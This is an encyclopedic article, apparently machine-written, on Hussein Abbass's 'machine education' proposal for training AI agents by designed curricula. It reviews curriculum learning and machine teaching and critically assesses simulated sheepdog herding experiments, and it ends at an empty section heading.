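# Machine education: Hussein Abbass's proposal to teach artificial agents by designed curricula

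## What machine education is and where the idea came from

Machine education is a proposal for planning the training of an artificial agent in the way that educators plan a course. Hussein Abbass, a professor of information technology at UNSW Canberra, has developed it since 2019 with Sondoss Elsawah, Eleni Petraki, Aya Hussein and others. Before training begins, the designer writes down what the agent must be able to do, breaks that task into skills, and prepares lessons and a test for each skill. Designers more often collect data, pick a learning method and train the machine until the results look good enough. In the group's usual test problem, a simulated sheepdog learns to gather strays and to drive the flock as separate skills with separate lessons. The ordinary approach might be to train one network on the whole job and check only whether the sheep arrive.

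Abbass dates his work on neural networks to 1997 and on "trusted autonomy" to 2014. In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (2015), Abbass, Petraki and colleagues define trusted autonomy as the study and design of the interaction between two parties, human or machine, that each act with some independence. They argue that a person who relies on a machine with no concept of trust merely has confidence in its performance, and that real trust needs a machine that understands what trust is. On that view, a machine has more to learn than its task, which probably helps explain the later interest in education.

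### Learning from examples and from rewards

Machine learning means fitting a model to experience instead of writing its rules by hand. The model in most of this work is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. In supervised training, someone supplies inputs with the right answers. The network computes an answer, a loss function measures how far off it is, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the examples, called epochs, the network will often do well on inputs that weren't in the examples.

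The examples normally come in random order, so nobody decides what the network learns first. The procedure also takes only small downhill steps and can therefore settle in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Both facts give a designer some reason to think about the order of the examples.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent without showing it the right answers. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a reward function returns a number that rates how well it is doing. Over many attempts, the agent shifts towards behaviour that brings higher rewards. The designer's job is to write the reward function. Clayton and Abbass (2019), in *Machine Teaching in Hierarchical Genetic Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an art that relies on experience, with no method that designers could pass on to each other.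 A reward may give an untrained agent too little information about how to improve, or the behaviour may be too complex to learn all at once. They add that even when training works, the agent can end up with a jumble of behaviours that is hard to explain.

### Starting small, curricula and machine teaching

A much-cited source in cognitive science for the idea that order matters is Elman (1993), *Learning and development in neural networks*. Elman built a small artificial language with some of the difficult features of a real one. Verbs agreed with their subjects in number, some verbs required an object and others did not allow one, and relative clauses could be nested. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", for example, *see* has to agree with *boys*, even though *dogs* is closer. A neural network read the sentences one word at a time and had to predict the next word. It failed when it was trained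 on the full language from the start, even on its own training sentences, and it failed again when Elman varied the starting weights, the architecture and the learning settings.

He then split the training into five phases. In the first, the network went through 10,000 simple sentences five times. In the next three phases, complex sentences replaced 2,500, then 5,000, then 7,500 of the simple ones, and the last phase used only complex sentences, again 10,000 of them. This time the network learnt the language and also handled new sentences. Elman compared its predictions with the actual likelihood of each next word. The cosine between the two averaged 0.852, where a perfect predictor would score 1.00.

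In a second experiment, Elman kept the sentences the same but limited the network's memory. He cut off its memory of earlier words after every third or fourth word, then lengthened the window in stages until no restriction remained. The first stage took longer than before (12 epochs against five), but the network again mastered the language. Elman preferred this version because he was studying childhood, and children hear the full language from the beginning while their memory grows. The first experiment is closer to curriculum design. Abbass, Elsawah and colleagues (2020) trace the field back to Elman in *Machine Education*, but they describe the experiment with growing memory.

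Elman himself pointed out that networks learn some problems better with all the data available at once, and that a network with only part of the data can get stuck on the wrong generalisation. Researchers later trained similar networks on invented languages without simplifying the input first. Whether an easy-to-hard order helps therefore depends on the problem and the learner, and a designer has to find out each time.

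Bengio, Louradour and colleagues introduced the name "curriculum learning" sixteen years later, in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), for training a model on easier examples or tasks before harder ones. In their version, easy training examples have the most weight at the start, harder ones gradually gain weight, and all are weighted equally by the end, so the last stage is ordinary training. With geometric shapes, for instance, the less variable shapes come first. Bengio and colleagues hypothesized that the network would reach a minimum sooner, and that the minimum would be better because the network carries over a solution from an easier version of the problem.

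Curricula can also order situations instead of data. Gee and Abbass (2019), in *Transparent Machine Education of Neural Networks for Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum Design*, cite a robot that learnt to fit a gear onto an axle by starting with the gear almost in place. As the robot improved, it started further and further from the goal.

Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defines machine teaching as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. This reverses machine learning, which starts from data and looks for a model. Singla and Zhu (2017), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a learner that must locate a cut-off point between 0 and 1. To get within a thousandth of it, a learner given random examples needs on the order of a thousand. A learner that chooses which points to ask about needs about ten, because it can halve the interval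 each time. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, one close to it on each side.

In Zhu's formulation, the saving depends on the teacher knowing both the target and how the learner learns. Singla and Zhu ask why anyone would teach a model they already have, and answer that the learner may be a human student, or a machine whose training an attacker wants to corrupt. Abbass's designer starts with a user's intention and a task for the agent to do, but has no finished model to copy. Abbass therefore uses "machine teaching" only for delivering the material, and "machine education" for designing the whole curriculum and choosing a teacher.

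### Who named it

The earliest use of "machine education" that Abbass's papers cite is the title of a 2017 workshop paper by Leu, Lakshika, Tang, Merrick and Barlow, *Machine education – the way forward for achieving trust-enabled machine agents*. It was a poster at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Abbass did not co-write it, but he had written the 2015 paper on trusted autonomy with Merrick and Barlow, and he has written a book with Leu and Tang. UNSW's *Back to school*, a news item from August 2021, describes machine education as a paradigm "piloted" by Abbass. That is fair if it means that he did most to turn the phrase into a method, but on present evidence the phrase came from Leu and his co-authors.

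The field's history also looks a little tidier in retrospect than it was. Leu and Tang (2019), in *On educating machine learners*, call the 2017 workshop the first meeting dedicated to machine education. The organisers' own announcement, NeurIPS's *Teaching Machines, Robots, and Humans*, describes it as a workshop on machine teaching. The announcement traces the study of machine teaching to the early 1990s and the mathematical theory of learning, and doesn't mention Elman. Leu and Tang start with Alan Turing, who speculated in 1950 about raising a machine's intelligence instead of building it, and they treat curriculum learning in 2009 as the real debut.

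Their review sorts the literature by what the educator hopes to gain. Work on faster learning is mostly curriculum learning. Work on greater competence centres on self-paced learning, in which the learner's progress, rather than a ranking drawn up beforehand, determines what counts as easy and what comes next. This addresses a weakness of curricula fixed in advance, which can stop matching the student's progress. But self-paced learning ignores what the teacher knows, and a later hybrid combines it with curriculum learning.

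For trustworthy AI, Leu and Tang want training to give agents values that steer them towards intended behaviour, and to teach them when to trust their partners. Most of the studies they found address the much narrower problem of training a network so that corrupted data does it less harm. In the workshop paper, for example, an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones, searched for a good order of training examples. The examples were handwritten digits, some deliberately mislabelled. The algorithm used no information about how the learner worked, and Leu and Tang offer this as a counter-example to Zhu's assumption that a teacher needs such information.

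Strong AI, by which they mean human-like general intelligence, had attracted the least work of the four aims. One of their examples, a 2016 Sudoku program by Leu and Abbass, learnt a set of primitive skills separately and then combined them through symbolic rules. Abbass was therefore already splitting tasks into skills before he borrowed any educational theory.

Leu and Tang call their own comparison with human education "forced" because it suggests that machines can already learn well enough for people to educate them as they do one another. A human pupil has a body, senses and a memory that supports a lifetime of learning, whereas a typical machine learner of the time had a single task. Leu and Tang keep the comparison because it is intuitive, and expect that no single framework will fit every kind of learner. The same caution applies to any general design procedure, including Abbass's,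 because success with one learner and one task is fairly weak evidence that the procedure will work for others.

### What Abbass's group set out to add

Abbass and colleagues saw a gap in the theory. They write that machine learning specialists had driven the field and concentrated on engineering data and models, making almost no use of the mature literature on how to teach people. They note three exceptions, two of which are papers by Abbass and his students. *A Comprehensive Review of Shepherding as a Bio-inspired Swarm-Robotics Guidance Approach* (2019) more specifically criticizes machine teaching for breaking a task into sub-tasks without addressing the pedagogical question of how to structure the experience through which a learner acquires a complex skill.

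In response, the group borrowed procedures that course designers already used. Clayton and Abbass took a ten-step model of instructional design that Dick and Carey devised in 1978 for people who write textbooks, workshops and computer-based courses. Gee and Abbass adapted a different scheme, George's "classical curriculum design". Petraki, who joined them for the 2020 paper, works in a faculty of education. The complaint about the earlier literature seems reasonable, but it shows only that few people had tried educational theory on machines. Experiments are needed to show whether the theory helps a machine in ways that sensible task-splitting would not.

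The group hopes that agents will learn faster, and that people will be able to understand and trust them because every part of the training has a stated purpose and a test. Abbass has made a larger claim in public, telling UNSW that machine education is "possibly our only practically sound hope" of designing ethical, trustworthy, transparent and reliable AI. The supporting experiments in the group's 2020 paper were limited to teaching agents to herd simulated sheep.

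Another aim is to let subject experts do the teaching. McCall, Hussein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a systematic educational framework for human-machine teaming*, observe that people who know a subject well often cannot pass their knowledge to an AI system because they lack the mathematical and technical skills. Their framework, Human Education AI Teaming (HEAT), uses educational theory to work out what the human and the machine each need to know, so that the expert can concentrate on explaining the subject and worry less about data and computation. They demonstrate it with the case of a livestock farmer who teaches an autonomous system to guide a flock.

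Researchers outside Canberra also wanted to make model-building more accessible. By 2017, some software researchers were using "machine teaching" in another sense, to mean tools and practices that let people build models without expertise in learning algorithms. The Canberra group has not always had the same user in mind. Gee and Abbass wrote their procedure for data engineers who know nothing about curriculum design, nearly the opposite of a farmer who knows sheep but has never trained a network. One method could serve both, but it would have to supply different things to each.

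The Australian Research Council funded work on the idea through the grant *Machine education for trusted multi-skilled evolutionary learners*, which gave UNSW A$580,000 to design "educational instruments" that non-experts could use to teach AI systems. The grant was to run from January 2020 to December 2023, and the council later extended it by a year. The University of Canberra lists a project by Petraki, Elsawah and Abbass called *Machine-teaching methodologies and algorithms for designing trusted multi-skilled evolutionary learners*, which is almost certainly the same work. It has the short title "Machine Education" and the same original dates. The 2020 paper also acknowledges support from the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force.

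## Turning a task into skills, lessons and tests

The fullest account of the procedure is the 2020 paper by Abbass, Elsawah, Petraki and Robert Hunjet, who worked for Australia's defence science organisation. Abbass and colleagues had presented it at an IEEE symposium in Xiamen in December 2019. The procedure begins with a user, U, who has an intent, I, and wants an artificial student to fulfil it by performing a task. A curriculum designer, CD, has to turn the intent into something that a machine can practise and a test can measure. Abbass and colleagues write the result as two lists, one inside the other:

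C = (T, K, S, G, Y)

Y = (L, LP, FA, SA)

C is the curriculum, and its last component, Y, is the syllabus. The table explains the other symbols, with invented examples for a simulated sheepdog. (T is the student and K the task, which is easy to get the wrong way round.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Student | The neural network that controls the dog |
| K | Task | Bring every sheep to the pen |
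| S | Skills | Gathering strays; driving the flock |
| G | Goals that measure whether the student has the skills | Gathers the flock in 90 trials out of 100 |
| L | Lessons | Situations in which one sheep has strayed, with the right move for each |
| LP | Lesson plan | Gathering before driving |
| FA | Formative assessments, used during learning to adjust the teaching | A gathering test after each lesson |
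| SA | Summative assessments, used at the end to judge the whole task | The full job with new flocks |

The teacher, R, is not part of the curriculum. Machine education covers C and the choice of R, and machine teaching starts when R delivers Y to T, although the paper's formal definitions also count finding the data for a lesson as machine teaching.

Abbass and colleagues divide the work into three steps, in which ∧ means "and":

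1. (I ∧ K) → (S ∧ G): turn the intent and the task into skills and goals.
2. (S ∧ G) → Y: turn the skills and goals into a syllabus.
3. (S ∧ G ∧ Y) → C: turn all of these into a curriculum.

They leave the third step to future work. It isn't obvious what that step would involve, since a designer who has finished the second step already has all five components of C. Presumably it would check that the components fit together.

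### From intent to skills and goals

For the first step, Abbass and colleagues propose participatory modelling. Jordan and Gray, in *Twelve questions for the participatory modeling community*, describe this as using what stakeholders know, including what they have never put into words, to build a formal representation that they all share. A farmer may see at once that a dog is pushing sheep too hard but be unable to give a distance or a speed. To build a model together, the farmer and the engineer must agree on something measurable. Participants usually agree on the problem, plan how to work, build the model, then criticise and revise it, repeating these steps several times. Elsawah had used such methods in environmental management, but the group reported that few people had applied them to education.

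The group suggests a model from system dynamics, a way of simulating systems that contain feedback. Such models are built from stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which change them. In the group's diagram, the student's skill level is a stock that lessons raise and forgetting lowers. A control loop compares the current level with the target and uses the gap to determine which lessons to draw from a pool, and how many.

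Suppose the sheepdog gathers the flock in 60 trials out of 100 and the target is 90. The teacher draws more gathering lessons to close the gap of 30. After each batch, a formative assessment measures the stock again, and once it reaches 90 the next skill's stock starts to fill. If it stays at 70 however many lessons the teacher draws, something is wrong with the lessons, the test or the student. Abbass and colleagues want the diagram to control the teaching, help diagnose cases like this one, and guide a human or machine teacher.

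They also hope to turn the diagram into a simulation that can compare theories of teaching. The simulation would need numbers for how much skill a lesson adds and how fast that skill decays, which the published diagram doesn't include. For a neural network, the obvious way to get those numbers is to run the lessons, so the simulation might not save much work. The paper also doesn't show how to take an actual user's intent through this first step, since its one worked example begins with the skills already chosen.

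### From skills to lessons

The second step uses scaffolding, an idea from Hammond and Gibbons's work on teaching English as a second language. Here it means splitting a curriculum into chunks and ordering them so that each builds on the last. Hammond and Gibbons list seven stages, and Abbass and colleagues use the first four: finding out what the student already knows, selecting tasks, sequencing them, and deciding how participants will work together. They postpone the other three, which concern language, texts and the student's awareness of its own thinking.

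A chunk, for a machine, is a small data set. Abbass and colleagues build up to a sequence of chunks through four definitions:

- **Machine learning.** Given a training set Γ of inputs and correct outputs, find the weights w that minimise the loss.
- **Machine teaching.** Given a model and its weights, find a training set Γ̂ that would produce an equivalent model if it replaced Γ.
- **Efficient machine teaching.** Do the same, but also make Γ̂ as simple as possible. A designer can measure complexity by the number of examples, by their entropy (roughly, their variety) or in some other way.
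- **Incremental efficient machine teaching.** Find a series of chunks, Γ̂₁, Γ̂₂ and so on, that together approach Γ̂, again with low loss and low complexity.

They concede that the smallest data set is not always best for a human, who may benefit from repetition, but they expect smaller sets to save a machine resources and working memory.

The second and third definitions cover much the same ground as Zhu's earlier formulation, which sets one optimisation inside another. If D is the training set and θ\* the target model, the teacher's problem is to choose D so as to minimise

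‖θ(D) − θ\*‖² + η|D|

where θ(D) is whatever the student learns from D. The first term measures how far the student ends up from the target. The second charges the teacher for each example, at a price η. But the teacher cannot set θ(D) directly, because the student has a problem of its own, which is to find the θ that minimises

Σ ℓ(x, y, θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, and the λ term penalises large weights. The teacher has to predict the student's solution to this second problem for every D the teacher might offer. The combined problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But Zhu lists simple learners for which it is tractable, such as linear and logistic regression.

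Singla and Zhu use a small example to show why the student's own problem matters. A student fits a line through the origin, y = θx, and the target slope is 2. If the teacher shows the point (1, 2), which lies on the target line, and λ is 0.5, the penalty pulls the slope towards zero and the student learns 1.33. To teach a slope of 2, the teacher must show the point (1, 3), which is off the line.

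Abbass and colleagues' formula for machine teaching has no equivalent of the student's problem. It fixes the model and its weights and selects the data that minimise the loss. The point (1, 2) meets this condition perfectly but teaches the wrong slope. Their accompanying text does require the data to "generate an equivalent model", but Zhu's version is the better one to implement. Zhu's coefficient η also sets how much accuracy to give up for one fewer example, whereas the efficient definition requires two minima at once without specifying the trade-off between them. Singla and Zhu give two other options, which are to fix the accuracy and minimise the teaching effort, or to fix the effort and maximise the accuracy.

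### Teaching in sequence

If a student receives all its data at once, the teacher only has to choose the set. A neural network updates its weights a little at a time, so the effect of an example depends on what the network has learnt already. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, worked out the consequences for a teacher who supplies one example per round and can observe the student in between. For each possible example, the student's squared distance from the target after the round equals

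old squared distance + step² × difficulty − 2 × step × usefulness

The step is the student's learning rate. Difficulty is the squared size of the change that the example calls for, and usefulness is how far that change points towards the target. The teacher picks the example that makes the total smallest. Early in training the errors are large, so difficulty dominates and the teacher tends to choose easy examples. Near the target, usefulness matters more and harder examples become worthwhile. The calculation therefore produces an easy-to-hard order without anyone ranking the examples first.

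Liu and colleagues also change the measure of good teaching, from the size of the training set to the number of rounds the student takes to converge. They prove that under certain conditions their teacher is never slower than one that picks examples at random, and can be exponentially faster. But these results are for linear models with well-behaved loss functions, and the strongest version of the teacher is given the target weights, the student's loss function and its learning procedure.

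Abbass and colleagues' incremental definition is looser, requiring only that the chunks add up to the right data set and, for a linear learner, that the weights after each chunk approach the target weights. It does not make the choice of the next chunk depend on the student's current state. The stock-and-flow loop does, so the two halves of the paper would complement each other, but the paper gives no equation connecting them.

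The chunks need not come from the original data. Abbass and colleagues call them "only guiding lessons", and a designer may invent examples that the finished agent will never meet. Bengio and colleagues' formal definition of a curriculum uses only examples from the final task. Each stage s draws an example z with a probability proportional to W_s(z)P(z), where P is the distribution of examples in the final task and W_s(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. From one stage to the next, no weight may fall and the variety of examples must grow, until every weight is 1.

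Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, one network trains on a widening range of examples, and no examples are removed. Abbass and colleagues train separate modules and then join them, and a module's data can be discarded once it is no longer needed. Bengio and colleagues leave "easy" undefined because the right measure may depend on the task. Abbass and colleagues order lessons by what they mean, so the designer doesn't have to rank them by difficulty but does need an account of their meaning.

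### Lessons with meanings

They call the full method Incremental Semantic Machine Teaching. It adds an ontology, written Ont, which is an explicit map of the concepts in the task and the relations between them. The lessons must satisfy two conditions:

Semantic(Γ̂ₜ) ∈ Ont

Linked(Semantic(Γ̂ₜ)) = Ont

The first condition requires the meaning of every chunk to be a concept in the ontology. The second requires the meanings, once linked, to cover the whole ontology. If the sheepdog's ontology contained only gathering and driving, a lesson on barking would break the first condition, and a syllabus without a driving lesson would break the second.

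Together these two conditions give a designer a useful checklist, but neither tests whether the data in a chunk teach the concept the designer has assigned to it. They also leave the order of the lessons open, even though the group calls its aim "semantic ordering". Abbass and colleagues assign the ordering to the Linked operator but don't say how to compute it. Unless the ontology records that one concept depends on another, a designer could shuffle the lessons and still meet both conditions.

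### Two lessons about swarms

The paper's example is a small classification problem about swarms, groups of agents that coordinate their movements. The paper describes each swarm with two numbers: the most common time between visits to successive landmarks and the most common distance between those landmarks. The ontology has swarming at the top and the concepts of speed and distance below it.

In lesson one, a network learns to recognise swarms for which 3×Time + 5×Distance ≥ 150, which Abbass and colleagues label "slow swarming over medium ranges". In lesson two, another network learns to recognise swarms for which 5×Time + 2×Distance ≥ 100, labelled "fast swarming over longer distances". The designer then freezes both networks' weights. This closes the drain in the stock-and-flow diagram, because the student cannot forget the first two lessons while it learns the third. In lesson three,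 the student learns to combine the two networks' outputs to tell the types of swarm apart.

The two boundary lines cross and divide the possible swarms into four regions. One point from each shows what the combined network has to work with:

| (Time, Distance) | 3×Time + 5×Distance | Meets lesson one's rule? | 5×Time + 2×Distance | Meets lesson two's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 20) | 160 | Yes | 140 | Yes |
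| (5, 30) | 165 | Yes | 85 | No |
| (30, 5) | 115 | No | 160 | Yes |
| (5, 10) | 65 | No | 45 | No |

If the first two networks have learnt their rules, the third lesson is easy because it only requires matching each of four pairs of answers to a type of swarm.

The labels, however, do not match the speeds. The swarm at (5, 30) covers 30 units of distance in 5 units of time, which is fast, but it meets only the rule labelled "slow". The swarm at (30, 5) takes 30 units of time to cover 5 and meets only the rule labelled "fast". Algebra shows that every swarm that meets only the "slow" rule moves faster than 2.25 units of distance per unit of time, and every swarm that meets only the "fast" rule moves more slowly than that. The labels may have been swapped by mistake, and the networks would classify swarms equally well either way. But anyone who used the labels to explain the networks would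 get speed backwards, which matters because the lessons are supposed to have meanings.

Swapping them back would not fix everything. Both rules mix time with distance, so neither lesson teaches speed or distance, the concepts in the ontology, on its own. Many swarms, such as the one at (20, 20), also meet both rules, so "fast" and "slow" at best describe regions that appear after the two answers are combined.

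The example also shows how little data an efficient teacher could need. Singla and Zhu point out that two examples can teach a straight boundary to a support vector machine, a learner that places the boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples on each side. For lesson one, (28, 20) as a "yes" and (22, 10) as a "no" would be enough, because the line 3×Time + 5×Distance = 150 passes halfway between them and at right angles to the line joining them. An ordinary neural network might draw a different line between the same two points, so it would probably need more examples.

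The example is very weak evidence for the method. Abbass and colleagues report no accuracy for any of the three lessons and no baseline, such as a single network of the same size trained on all the data at once. With two straight boundaries, such a network might do just as well. The data are synthetic, and the designers knew the true rule before they wrote the lessons. The example therefore illustrates the steps well but leaves out the hard part of most real tasks, which is that nobody can write the rule down.

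### When nobody knows the rule

A designer who has no rule can often still recognise success. Singla and Zhu allow for this by replacing the distance from a target model with the student's error on an evaluation set, so the teacher needs good test cases but no target weights. If the teacher also doesn't know how the student learns, it can search by trial and error, as the evolutionary algorithm in the 2017 workshop paper did. This can take many training runs, and the result depends heavily on the test.

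The group's later work on swarms relies more on experts. Hussein, Elsawah and colleagues (2021), in *A machine education approach to swarm decision-making in best-of-n problems*, used knowledge of swarm robotics to identify the skills, the agents' limitations and the performance measures, and knowledge of machine learning to choose an algorithm for each skill. Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022), in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, described a similar scheme in enough detail to follow. Their agents move over a grid of black and white cells and must together decide which colour is more common. Each agent can sense the colour of its own cell, but not of others, and can exchange opinions with its neighbours. Some agents may be malicious and broadcast the wrong answer.

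Wise and colleagues took three skills from earlier work and added a fourth:

- Skill 1 is navigation, first alone and then among other agents. The measure is the number of different cells that an agent visits, and the reward is one point for each new cell.
- Skill 2 is choosing between sensing and broadcasting, measured by how often the agents broadcast the correct opinion. The agents have to navigate during this test, so skill 1 must come first.
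- Skill 3 is deciding when to commit to an answer. The test is the same except that agents may now finish early, and the measures are correct commitments and decision time.
- Skill 4 is adjusting the weight that an agent gives to each of the two opinions, as a defence against malicious agents. One measure is how far the agent's running estimate is from the correct answer.

This scheme uses no ontology, and nobody had to know the ideal behaviour in advance. The teacher did need to know the majority colour of every grid and the position of every agent, which is easy in a simulation but much harder in a field. Agents that used the fourth skill, adjusting the weights, did not do significantly better than agents that kept them constant. Wise and colleagues suggest that the ordinary way of averaging opinions may already protect the swarm. An expert can therefore propose a plausible skill that the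 task doesn't need, and comparing agents with and without the skill can reveal this.

Someone who does want an ontology may have to build it. For shepherding, *Towards Ontology-Guided Learning for Shepherding* (Campbell, 2021) proposed using symbolic prior knowledge to divide up the problem, so that the learner could concentrate on the numerical details. *Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) then provided an ontology for shepherding and for teams of humans and AI agents more generally. Suitable ontologies may be scarcer in other fields. *The need for the multiple robots ontology* (Olivares-Alarcos, Pignaton de Freitas and colleagues) finds that existing robot ontologies, including an IEEE standard, fall short for teams of robots.

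A designer can order the lessons by some measurable difficulty or let the student's progress decide the order, as in self-paced learning. *An empirical comparison of syllabuses for curriculum learning* (2018) found that the fastest syllabus differed from task to task. The best hand-made syllabus worked through the tasks in order of difficulty but kept mixing in examples from all of them. An automated method called Predictive Gain was competitive with every hand-made syllabus. A designer with no strong theory of the task would therefore do well to train one student on an automated syllabus and another on the designed one, then give both the same final test.

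## Three curricula for a simulated sheepdog, and their results

Shepherding means steering a group of agents to a goal from outside the group, as a dog steers sheep. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a person gives short commands, the dog works out where to stand, and the flock moves because each sheep reacts to what is near it. The dog never touches the sheep, so it has to learn how its position makes them move. Crowd control and oil-spill recovery pose similar problems.

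Abbass's group started from a model that Daniel Strömbom and colleagues published in 2014. Each simulated sheep moves away from the dog, avoids bumping into other sheep, drifts towards the middle of its neighbours and tends to keep its heading, with some random noise. The dog follows one rule, which depends on the number of sheep (N), the distance at which sheep react to each other (r), and the distance from the flock's centre to the furthest sheep (R).

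- If R is less than r × N^(2/3), the dog drives. It heads for a point r × √N behind the centre, on the side away from the goal.
- Otherwise it collects. It heads for a point just beyond the furthest sheep, at a distance of R + r from the centre.

With 64 sheep and r = 2, for example, the threshold is 32 units. If one sheep has strayed 40 units from the centre, the dog goes to a point 42 units out and pushes it back. Once every sheep is within 32 units of the centre, the dog moves to a point 16 units behind the centre and pushes the whole flock.

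The rule is brittle. Hussein, Petraki and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Swarm Shepherding Using Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a test in which an obstacle density of only 4% reduced a single dog's success rate to zero. Performance also falls as the flock grows. This is the practical reason to want a dog that learns. But all three of the group's experiments use open fields, where simple rules already cope with small flocks, so they mainly test the teaching.

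### Ten steps to a reward function

Clayton and Abbass trained their dog by evolution. They gave 50 small neural networks random weights, let each one control a dog, scored the results with a reward function and bred the next generation from the better networks. They used Dick and Carey's ten steps as a guide when writing the reward function.

| Dick and Carey's step | What it became for the sheepdog |
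|---|---|
| 1. Identify the goal | Shepherding, with Strömbom's sheep |
| 2. Analyse the instruction | Collecting and driving, each split into measurable sub-skills |
| 3. Identify entry behaviours | The network's inputs (relative positions) and outputs (direction and speed) |
| 4. Write performance objectives | Plain statements, such as reaching the driving position without scattering the herd |
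| 5. Develop assessments | A simulated field for each skill |
| 6. Develop a strategy | 250 generations, with 10 simulations per behaviour |
| 7. Develop the instruction | Code for the two reward functions |
| 8. Conduct formative evaluation | Training on each skill alone |
| 9. Revise the instruction | Small changes to the rewards during step 8 |
| 10. Conduct summative evaluation | Training on both skills at once, and a comparison with a simpler reward |

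In the second and most important step, Clayton and Abbass keep splitting a skill until they can write a formula that shows whether the dog has learnt it. For example, "collect the strays" has no obvious formula, so they split it into smaller skills such as "get closer to the collecting point", which has one.

Their collecting reward adds up several such formulas at every time step. The dog earns points for heading towards the collecting point and for getting nearer to it, and it loses points if it disturbs sheep on the way. Moving the stray towards the flock earns twice as much per unit of distance as moving the dog into position. Losing ground costs twice as much as gaining it earns, so a dog that paces back and forth ends up with a lower score. The driving reward has the same structure, with the flock's centre in place of the stray and the goal in place of the flock's centre. (As printed,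 the reward for getting closer comes out negative because the formula subtracts the old distance from the new one. Anyone who copies it should reverse the sign.)

The dogs succeeded in 90% of cases at collecting and 80% at driving when they learnt each skill separately, but in only 50% when they learnt both at once. Training with an intuitive reward, written without the ten steps, gave a 20% success rate. Clayton and Abbass attribute the drop to 50% to a larger search space and to interference between the skills, since it isn't clear how a reward should weigh progress on one against the other. The average score also varied more than twice as much between simulations when the dogs learnt both.

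The gap between 50% and 20% is encouraging but weak evidence. If both figures are counts out of 10 simulations, which seems likely given the round numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six. The intuitive reward was also easy to beat. Clayton and Abbass acknowledge that it gave the dog no incentive to fetch strays, which is half the job. They revised the designed reward whenever they saw behaviour they didn't want, but they mention no such revisions to the intuitive one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra tuning, which a designer could do without Dick and Carey's model.

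The experiment doesn't test an order of lessons either, because the dogs in the final comparison learnt both skills together. Clayton and Abbass favour a separate model for each skill, but they don't report how well separately trained models joined by a switch perform the whole task.

### Six stages and 480 games

Gee and Abbass built such a dog in the same year, although theirs learnt by copying a person. Their procedure has six stages:

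1. **Define the task.** One dog must bring 50 to 200 sheep to a fixed goal in a field without obstacles.
2. **Decompose it.** The task splits into collecting, driving and switching between them, and these depend on lower-level skills such as moving and estimating where to stand.
3. **Find out what makes it hard.** Gee and Abbass varied five factors, including the size of the flock and the speed of the dog relative to the sheep, and measured success rates and completion times.
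4. **Design the curriculum.** This covers the aims, the assessments, the data that the learner needs and the lessons.
5. **Build a game** whose levels match the lessons.
6. **Play it** and record the moves as training data.

The driving lessons began with the dog behind the flock, then randomised all the positions. The collecting lessons began with the dog directly behind a single stray, then randomised the positions, then scattered the whole flock. Within each lesson, the flock grew from 50 sheep to 100 and then to about 190. Gee played 480 games, steering the dog with a mouse, which produced about 200,000 training examples.

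The curriculum agent consisted of two networks, one for collecting and one for driving, with 10 hidden nodes each. The baselines were single networks that learnt from games of the whole task. All the agents then faced the same 100 test runs.

| Agent | Hidden nodes | Training examples | Success rate | Closest the flock's centre came to the goal (mean) | Furthest sheep from the centre (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
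| Curriculum | 10 + 10 | 53,890 | 32% | 36.2 | 64.4 |
| Baseline, equal data | 20 | 54,629 | 7% | 52.3 | 90.8 |
| Baseline, double data | 20 | 107,986 | 22% | 38.8 | 83.6 |

Two further baselines with only 10 hidden nodes succeeded in 2% and 7% of runs. The curriculum agent clearly beat the baseline with equal data, but its lead over the baseline with double the data could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The description could also mean that each of the curriculum agent's networks had 53,890 examples. If so, the baseline with double the data is the fair comparison, and the curriculum's advantage is much less certain.

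Gee and Abbass report that the two distance measures did not differ significantly from those of the equal-data baseline, with p-values of 0.34 for driving and 0.23 for collecting. These p-values appear to be wrong. Dividing each difference by the baseline's standard deviation very nearly reproduces them, but a standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary. A comparison between two averages needs the standard error of the difference. For driving, the difference is 16.17 and its standard error is

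√((37.91² + 38.98²) / 100) ≈ 5.4

so the two agents are about 3.0 standard errors apart. For collecting, the gap is about 5.4 standard errors. Chance would very rarely produce either. Against the baseline with double the data, the gaps are 0.5 for driving and 3.9 for collecting. The curriculum agent therefore kept the flock tighter than both of these baselines did, a stronger result than Gee and Abbass claimed. The calculation covers only the variation between test runs, however. They seem to have trained each agent once, and a second training run might have turned out differently.

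They also trained the agents on varying amounts of data, and found that the curriculum agent's success rate rose 4.3 times as fast per example as the equal-data baseline's. That ratio may not hold for larger data sets, because the baseline's trend line gives a success rate of about 14% at 107,986 examples, but the baseline trained on that many reached 22%.

A bigger problem is that the agents differed in more than their lessons. Gee and Abbass hand-coded the curriculum agent's switch, using Strömbom's own condition, so it didn't have to learn one of the three parts of the task. Each baseline had to learn when to switch inside its single network. The curriculum agent also had separate networks and a different set of examples. Any of these differences could explain the 32%, and none of them requires a particular order of lessons. Gee and Abbass credit the split into behaviours and the better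 examples.

Two more agents would have helped to tell the explanations apart. One would have had the same switch and two networks but learnt from ordinary games split into collecting and driving stretches. The other would have been taught the same lessons in random order.

The pass mark was also odd. Gee and Abbass counted an assessment as successful if the curriculum agent beat the baseline, whereas a farmer would want an absolute standard. An agent that failed 68 runs out of 100 could therefore pass its final assessment.

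### One skill where people see two

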